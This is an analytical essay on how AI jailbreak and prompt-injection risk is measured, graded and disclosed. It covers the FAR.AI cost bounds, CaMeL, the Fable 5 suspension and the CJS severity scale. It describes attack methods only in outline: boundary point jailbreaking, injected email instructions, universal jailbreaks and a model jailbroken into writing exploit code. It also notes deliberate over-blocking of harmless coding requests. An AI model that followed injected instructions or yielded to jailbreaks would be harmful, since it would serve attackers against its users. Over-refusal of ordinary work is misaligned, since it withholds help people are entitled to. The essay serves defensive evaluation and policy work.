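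Judging errors make the biology result harder to interpret. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that achieved every biology goal would score about 67% and not count as universal. The judge may do better on the clear answers a jailbreak that strong would produce, and ten jailbreaks did pass the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it seems. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because people who checked 200 responses from two of their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no successes that the judge could have missed.

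### What the $14,200 bound covers

It may seem odd that a search which found nothing can produce a price. The estimate is roughly a product of three quantities:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried}.$$

When the search fails, only the number of candidates an attacker would need to try is unknown. If none of $n$ random candidates is universal, the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for zero successes in 720 attempts. An attacker who picks candidates at random from that pool will therefore need to try at least $n/3$ on average to find a universal one, or 333 for $n = 1{,}000$.

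This is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount.

The bound also depends on how much FAR.AI searched. Twice as many failed candidates would have roughly doubled it without making any model safer. This is why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same figure, although one may be much harder to break than the other.

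Most importantly, the bound holds only for random picks from FAR.AI's pool. The pool has over 100 million combinations, but an attacker can choose from it deliberately or use attacks outside it. About 6% of the random candidates were universal for Grok, compared with 77% of those the expert chose from the same techniques. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. An expert attacking Grok would therefore need about a twelfth as many candidates as the random search did. The expert's failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is useful additional evidence for those models, though it comes from one person who wasn't optimising the attacks for any particular model.

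FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Gleave, says the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks are especially effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run across so many combinations and goals. The bound is therefore least informative about the attacks that matter most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

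Davies and colleagues published one such attack in February 2026, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Their program developed universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the defence that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. The only feedback it needed was whether the classifier had flagged each message. The attack triggers many flags, so a company that watches for patterns across messages might catch it. It shows that a failed search with one kind of method is weak evidence of what another kind would find, though it doesn't show that Fable 5 would break.

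FAR.AI says in its announcement that the result for the two strongest models "is not a certificate of safety" and that the team withheld some attacks. It presents the test as a minimum standard, much as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. A model that fails the test can be broken with well-known techniques that competitors already block.

Newer models have appeared since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Because these rates are for attacks Gray Swan already had, they can't be converted into the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which also depends on how many goals each attack achieves.

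### Proofs about images and text

A proof can replace the search if it shows that no attack in a precisely defined class works. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave such a proof for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

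Suppose that the classifier gives the most common answer on a share $p$ of noisy copies. An attacker changes the image by a distance $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Cohen and colleagues proved that the share can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

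where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than $z$. The answer stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every change smaller than the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. No attack within that distance can change the answer, even one that hasn't been invented yet or one designed with full knowledge of the defence. More noise increases $\sigma$ but makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers $p$.

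The guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was provably correct within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. An image of the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over them, each value moves by about a third of a step on a scale of 255, much less than the 8 steps that researchers often allow. Rotating the photograph or putting a sticker on the object usually moves the image far outside the radius.

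The proof shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can have a large radius too. The developer can only estimate $p$ from thousands of noisy copies, which makes the certificate slow to compute and leaves a small chance, such as 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong.

Text has no equally natural measure of distance, but narrower proofs are possible. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers attackers who append up to $d$ tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful request. Its defence removes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. One of these versions must be the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would catch that request alone. The proof does not cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding to it.

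### Agents that cannot follow injected instructions

A developer can defend against prompt injection without having to recognise attacks, by restricting what untrusted text can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which splits an agent into two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from emails and web pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against security rules before any action such as sending an email.

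Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger. The program has no step for sending files, and the model that reads the email can't add one, however persuasive the hidden instructions are. So there is no need to estimate a success rate for this kind of attack.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test environment, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest drop, but the design doesn't suit tasks where the agent can't determine what to do until it has read the untrusted text, such as following the setup instructions on an unfamiliar web page.

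The design also doesn't make the content of an answer trustworthy. If a recipe page contains hidden text praising a frying pan, the summary may still praise the pan, since the user asked for a summary. The design doesn't protect against bad rules either. If the user asks the agent to send a document to the address in a colleague's notes, someone who can edit the notes can change the address. Only a rule about who may receive the document will stop this, and somebody has to write it. If the rules are so strict that the user has to approve so many steps, the user may start approving everything.

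### Proofs about software

The software around a model can also have flaws, such as the ones in Claude Code's sandbox. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of them. An engineer states a property of a program in mathematical language and writes a proof that the program has it, and a computer checks every step.

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One set of proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash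 with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

That sentence states the main limits of the guarantee, which doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or failures other than memory errors. Within those limits, it covers every input, which no amount of testing could do.

A correct proof can also mislead, because it depends on the stated property and on the assumptions behind it. *SoK* (2024), another version of *Guarantees in Security*, gives examples from verified software. Researchers found two bugs that a proof had missed, one because the stated property was incomplete and the other because an axiom was false. Five years after a team proved that seL4 controls the flow of information through storage, the Spectre attack violated that property through a flaw in the processor, which the proof had assumed to behave correctly.

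Herley's analysis fits the seL4 case well. An attack can refute an assumption about what attackers can't do, as Spectre did here, but assumptions about what attackers can do can't be refuted, because a defence against an attack nobody would ever attempt looks exactly like a defence that works. Developers therefore can't use proofs to identify unnecessary defences.

None of these software proofs covers jailbreaks. "No memory error" has an exact definition that a computer can check, but nobody has written one for "no help with a chemical weapon". An attacker can also trick an agent into emailing a confidential file even if the email library is verified, because the library is supposed to send the files it receives.

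## How the severity of a single finding is judged

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. Finding a jailbreak in a chatbot is therefore no surprise, and people who receive a report of one have to judge how bad it is. Software companies have long had to judge the severity of ordinary flaws, and the new scales for jailbreaks borrow from their methods.

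### CVSS and EPSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which dates from 2019, an analyst answers a few questions about the flaw and looks up a number for each answer. If the damage stays within the flawed component, the score is the sum of two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{impact} &= 6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big],\\
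\text{exploitability} &= 8.22 \cdot V \cdot K \cdot P \cdot U.
\end{aligned}$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low loss and 0.56 for high loss. The other four variables depend on whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network ($V$), how complex the attack is ($K$), what privileges it requires ($P$) and whether a user has to do something first ($U$). The analyst rounds the sum up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0 even if it is easy to exploit.

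If anyone on the internet can take complete control of a program without logging in, the impact is 5.87 and the exploitability is 3.89, which gives a score of 9.8. If the victim has to click on a link first, $U$ drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8.

The basic CVSS score doesn't account for how many people use the program or whether anyone has ever exploited the flaw. CVSS has optional adjustments for some of this, but Resilient Cyber complains that most organisations never make them and treat the basic score as a measure of risk. It cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

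The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. The statistical model uses more than 1,400 inputs, including data from companies that monitor attacks. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1%, and another has 7.5 and 40%. Attackers would exploit about one in 1,000 flaws like the first within 30 days, and about 400 in 1,000 like the second. According to Resilient Cyber, a company can reduce its risk as much with EPSS as with CVSS while doing an eighth of the repair work.

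The main criticism of EPSS is that it leaves out what an attack would do to a particular organisation. A flaw with a 40% probability of exploitation may affect only a test computer with nothing valuable on it. EPSS is also of little use for jailbreaks, because it covers only flaws with a CVE record, which jailbreaks usually lack.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped setting federal repair deadlines by CVSS score. It now uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a procedure in which the user answers questions about exploitation and exposure to decide how urgently to act. Resilient Cyber prefers combining all of these methods, and notes that the data for the newer procedure are still incomplete.

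### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a government had to judge how severe a jailbreak was without an agreed scale. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

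The directive is unpublished, and much of the record comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, but the company had received only verbal evidence of one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* adds that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use. It also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither source explains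 how the government judged the severity of the finding.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

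The thousands of hours are evidence about universal jailbreaks. They say little about whether the narrow one that Amazon found was harmful.

Anthropic's better argument was that the jailbreak added little. On June 12, the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. By June 30, it had also tried the exploit demonstration on other models. All eight that it named could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the reported outputs added almost no harm, since an attacker could have obtained them elsewhere.

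This comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Suppose a jailbreak lets people use a strong model to search any program for flaws, but the researchers who report it try it only on a program with easy ones. Weaker models will find the same flaws, so the jailbreak will look harmless, even though the strong model could find much harder flaws in another program. To rule this out, someone would have to use the technique on programs with harder flaws and compare the models on those. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but describes no such test.

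Anthropic also calls the behaviour routine defensive work. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. In a July post on its safeguards, Anthropic rates searching for flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, but rates exploit development as high-risk and aims to block it. Amazon therefore seems to have found a failure of the safeguards, though possibly a harmless one.

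Independent views of the finding are scarce. Resilient Cyber mentions a podcast in which Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, discussed parts of the Amazon report that she had reviewed. It also gives Anthropic's view that the work was routine. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before the controls ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, and it was reported by the company being assessed.

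Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the finding "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but mention it while arguing that limited jailbreaks can still be dangerous in high-risk fields. Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's tests in July, though Anthropic had improved the model's safeguards by then.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that these particular outputs gave attackers little help. It doesn't show that the government was wrong to worry about the technique, because the government may have known more than it has published.

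### A repair reported as a rate

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

The government acted on a single exploit, and Anthropic responded with a success rate of under 1% for one technique. That rate depends on how many variants the testers tried and how they judged the responses, and Anthropic's announcement reports neither. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic attributes only a general opinion about the safeguards to CAISI.

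The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many, but even a low rate of false alarms can matter when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of every million requests use the technique, and the classifier catches 99% of them but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. For every million requests, it will stop about ten attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it stops will be harmless. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example of this kind of problem. A request to Fable 5 for research on jailbreaks triggered a classifier, and Opus 4.8 took over.

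Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak only gets responses to requests within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor.

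A larger safety margin can increase the number of reported jailbreaks, because the system blocks more harmless responses that a jailbreak could unlock. A simple count would then make the more cautious system look less safe.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and that governments had none for deciding when to act. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of the Mythos models.

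The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
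| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only an expert can tell which two are real, the capability gain is smaller because the attacker still needs that expertise. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker a lot of help but take weeks of careful prompting to use.

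Let $g$, $b$, $e$ and $d$ be the scores on the four axes, in the order of the table. The initial level is

$$\text{initial level} =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } g = 0,\\
L(g+b+e+d) & \text{if } g > 0,
\end{cases}$$

where $L$ converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public, easy to use and works on everything. CVSS treats a flaw with no impact the same way.

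Assessors may raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the model has produced something dangerous enough on its own to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known problems.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a standard way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

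### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in the very widely used logging software Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that the flaw has a CVSS score of 10 and that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in late 2021.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and made it find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. The attacker would have had a way into a huge number of computers that nobody was yet defending.

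The technique could still have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on this one vulnerability. A low total might then have understated the danger, which is a good reason to let assessors raise the level. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

If someone used a jailbreak to make a model find Log4Shell today, $g$ would be 0 because every scanner already detects it. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without the jailbreak, has changed.

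The Log4j flaw still has a CVSS score of 10, because CVSS rates the flaw itself, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds. Anyone still running an unpatched copy of Log4j is in serious danger, but the jailbreak doesn't add to that danger.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS and lists its three criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

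The criteria in the Forum's headline closely resemble the first three axes of the CJS scale. The clearest difference is that they leave out discoverability. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak's score rises when someone posts the technique online, because more attackers can then use it. A rating without discoverability is more stable but less useful for deciding what to fix today. Anthropic drafted CJS with its Glasswing partners, whereas the Forum's members include OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

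### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object to how developers currently grade jailbreaks. Companies use rubrics that outsiders often can't see, and one company may give top severity to a finding that hardly interests another. Companies also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful attack.

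The CJS floor only partly solves this problem. It prevents a company from lowering a level after the scoring, but the company can still choose the scores, and a zero for capability gain is enough to make a finding CJS-0, or informational. If Anthropic's tests were right and complete, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0 under the rule Anthropic itself proposed, even though that jailbreak had just taken the company's best model off the market.

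This is a reason to check the rule carefully, but it doesn't make the rule wrong. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm, whoever points this out. An outsider with the report could also check fairly easily whether other models can do the same, by running the same prompts on them.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an outside body to own the scale, since software vendors would face similar doubts if they scored their own flaws. Its first choice is OWASP, a nonprofit security organisation that is developing a broader system called AIVSS. The author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies, so the developers would still have a say but not sole control.

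The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, without government oversight.

The US government hasn't offered a public alternative. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but chose not to publish it. If the government restricts a company's model, the company may therefore not know what standard the model failed.

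Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promoted a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent death or serious harm, or at least $1 billion in property damage was at risk. This is a threshold for expected harm, and no CJS level corresponds to it. To convert a CJS level into expected harm, officials would have to estimate how many attackers would use the jailbreak and what they would do with it.

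### Moving baselines

The baseline can also change without anyone fixing a vulnerability. If a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so they gain less capability from jailbreaking a well-protected one. Every developer could then rate jailbreaks of its own model as minor because the others are no better. FAR.AI subtitled its leaderboard announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each broke for under $300, show that capable models with weak safeguards are already available.

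Measuring against the current baseline still seems right for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing new won't stop them. But it is a poor way to judge whether the industry as a whole is safe, which would require comparing what attackers can do with all available models to what they could do with none.

A rating also needs a date and a list of the tools in the baseline. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a CJS-0 from July means that the jailbreak was always harmless or only that other models had caught up by then.

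### Information lost in a sum

The more general objection to a single score is that very different jailbreaks can have the same one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier scale for which the whole formula is public:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,v + 0.15\,m + 0.3\,r + 0.3\,f).$$

Here $v$ is the share of vendors affected, $m$ the share of models, $r$ the share of test subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and $f$ the average fidelity of the model's output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95.

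A jailbreak that affects one vendor and three of the ten models, but works on every subject with a fidelity of 100%, also scores 6.95. It is an urgent problem for one company, whereas the previous jailbreak is a problem for most of the industry. Worse, a jailbreak that affects every vendor, model and subject with a fidelity of only 10% scores higher than both, at 7.3, although its output may be nearly useless.

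A sum makes more sense on the CJS scale, which Anthropic describes as logarithmic in spirit. The harm to expect from an attack is the product $Npw$ of its reach, its chance of success and the harm each success adds, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

$$\log(N p w) = \log N + \log p + \log w,$$

so adding scores is reasonable if one more point always multiplies the harm by about the same factor. This also explains why zero gain needs a separate rule. If $w$ is zero, the product is zero, but its logarithm is minus infinity, which no ordinary score can represent.

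Nobody has yet shown that a point for discoverability multiplies the harm as much as a point for capability gain. If it doesn't, ranking jailbreaks by their total will put some in the wrong order. Publishing the four scores beside the level would reduce this problem, since readers could apply their own weights. Analysts already do something similar with CVSS scores, which usually come with a short code listing the answers behind them.

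Resilient Cyber points out that the four axes also leave out where the model is running and what it can access. A developer can't know this for every customer, so each customer would have to adjust the rating. Experience with CVSS suggests that few will.

### The dispute over disclosure

Nobody can judge the severity of a jailbreak if its discoverer never reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has fixed, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. Neither agreement seems to clearly allow a researcher to warn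 another company whose model has the same weakness.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe but has no way to explain how the jailbreak works.

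The companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have fixed it. Google also argues that a reporting programme designed for quick repairs doesn't suit such problems, because they take long-term work in several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, because Anthropic had a new classifier 18 days after the directive, though only for one technique.

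In software security, researchers traditionally give the vendor a few months to fix a flaw and then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let people who find jailbreaks describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They could tell governments and other affected companies sooner, but full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. This seems a sensible compromise, because small changes to a published prompt might get past a fix that blocks the original.

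Testing for harmful output usually violates a developer's terms of use, so researchers can't be sure they are safe from legal action. Legal risk may also make developers less willing to cooperate, because they may worry that a written record of a dangerous jailbreak will help someone sue them later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this is one reason reports go unanswered, but they have no direct evidence.

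Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure after the suspension, not because cyber jailbreaks are the most severe.

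Under a March 2025 agreement, developers in the Frontier Model Forum share information with each other about weaknesses in their models, which may include jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Outsiders can't tell how much they use the agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected company and the government at the same time. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, though it depends on developers' willingness to respond. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in how reports are handled. Barton-Cooper is a researcher whose report went unanswered, and Gleave heads an organisation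 that tests models for developers.

A clearinghouse might have shortened the Fable 5 dispute. On the day of the directive, Anthropic was still inferring which report had prompted it. With a clearinghouse, the company and the government would have received the same report and severity grade, and outside specialists could have checked whether other models produced the same exploit before anyone suspended access. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Those statistics would not show how often criminals use a jailbreak, which an equivalent of EPSS would have to predict. Much of the evidence for that is in the developers' logs.

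## Which decisions each kind of report can support

A company that lets an AI agent read its incoming mail needs to know which attacks that mail will contain. It cannot learn this from a success rate or a published exploit, and the expected number of breaches can vary a hundredfold depending on which attacks arrive.

### An agent that reads 1,000 documents a day

Suppose the agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains a prompt injection. That makes 36.5 attacks a year. If the attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, as they did against Claude Opus 4.5 in the public competition with 13 models, the company can expect about 0.2 breaches a year. If attackers adopt an exploit that works 60% of the time, like Rehberger's main attack on Claude Code, the company can expect about 22 breaches a year. The two rates come from different products and tests, so they only illustrate the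 range.

Most companies would be somewhere in between. If a share $x$ of the hostile documents carries the exploit, the expected number of breaches a year is

$$B(x) = 36.5\,\big[0.005(1-x) + 0.6x\big] \approx 0.18 + 21.7x.$$

At $x = 1\%$ this is 0.4, so putting the exploit in one hostile document out of 100 more than doubles the number of breaches. Measuring the exploit's success rate more precisely would help less. Even at a 15% success rate, the low end of the plausible range for Rehberger's attack, the company would have more than five breaches a year if every attacker used it.

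The company can't easily measure $x$. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no hostile documents about 90% of the time. Past incidents are a better guide, but $x$ may rise quickly after somebody publishes an exploit.

### Expected loss and the worst case

Suppose each breach costs $20,000. The company could prevent these breaches by removing the agent's ability to send data outside, but this would cost $50,000 a year in lost work.

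| Expected yearly cost | Nobody uses the exploit | Every attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent as it is | $3,650 | $438,000 |
| Remove the ability to send data | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Let $L(d,\theta)$ be the loss from decision $d$ if the world is in state $\theta$, such as "every attacker uses the exploit". One rule is to minimise the expected loss, and the other is to minimise the largest loss:

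$$\min_d \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,L(d,\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_d \max_\theta L(d,\theta).$$

Under the expected-loss rule, the company should restrict the agent if it thinks the chance that attackers will adopt the exploit is above about 11%. Under the worst-case rule, it should restrict the agent whatever that chance is, because $50,000 is less than $438,000. Two people who accept the same success rate and the same exploit can therefore disagree about whether to restrict the agent.

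Minimising expected loss is reasonable when losses are moderate and recoverable and the company has some data on the attacks it receives. The rule's weakness is that $P(\theta)$ depends partly on the decision itself. If many companies leave their agents unrestricted because few attackers use an exploit, using it becomes more profitable.

Guarding against the worst case is reasonable when one failure could do irreversible harm, nobody can estimate the probabilities, and the precaution's drawbacks are tolerable. Without limits, though, this rule would forbid almost every product, since someone can always imagine a worse attack. Somebody has to decide which scenarios to take seriously, and that requires some judgment of how likely they are.

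For an ordinary office agent, minimizing expected loss with a pessimistic guess for $x$ seems the better rule. If a breach costs more than about $274,000, the choice of rule doesn't matter, because restricting the agent is cheaper even if nobody ever uses the exploit.

### Choosing between products

Success rates are the most useful reports for choosing which model to buy, because a buyer needs to compare models and most exploits concern one product. CAISI concludes from the competition with 13 models that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. It adds that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant to attacks, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant.

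The buyer also needs both rates to be measured with the same goals, attackers and number of attempts, and needs separate results for the goals that would do the most harm. The likely mistake is to compare figures from two companies' system cards when one figure is for a single attempt and the other is for 200.

A published exploit alone is a weak reason to reject a product. Famous products attract more researchers, so a rival with no published exploits may have been studied less. An exploit should affect the choice if the rival resists the same attack, or if the vendor refuses to fix a flaw in something the buyer depends on.

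### Releasing a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies make this decision in two stages. They first assess whether a model has capabilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

For the second stage, the most useful report comes from an adaptive search for exploits and records how much effort the search took. If testers find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in an afternoon, a low average attack success rate over thousands of other requests offers little reassurance. The developer also needs to know how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and how quickly it could repair or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't withdraw downloaded copies, so it has good reason to put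 more emphasis on the worst case.

A likely mistake is to treat a near-zero score on a static attack set as evidence that the safeguards will hold. Another is to test each safeguard only by itself. The Forum's report recommends testing them together too, because components that work alone can create new weaknesses when combined.

### Designing a system around a model

A designer can learn more from one exploit than from a low success rate. If some injection will eventually get through, the designer needs to know what the agent could then do. In the document-reading example, halving the 0.5% success rate would prevent about 0.09 breaches a year and might not stop the exploit. Removing the agent's ability to send data would prevent the leak in both cases.

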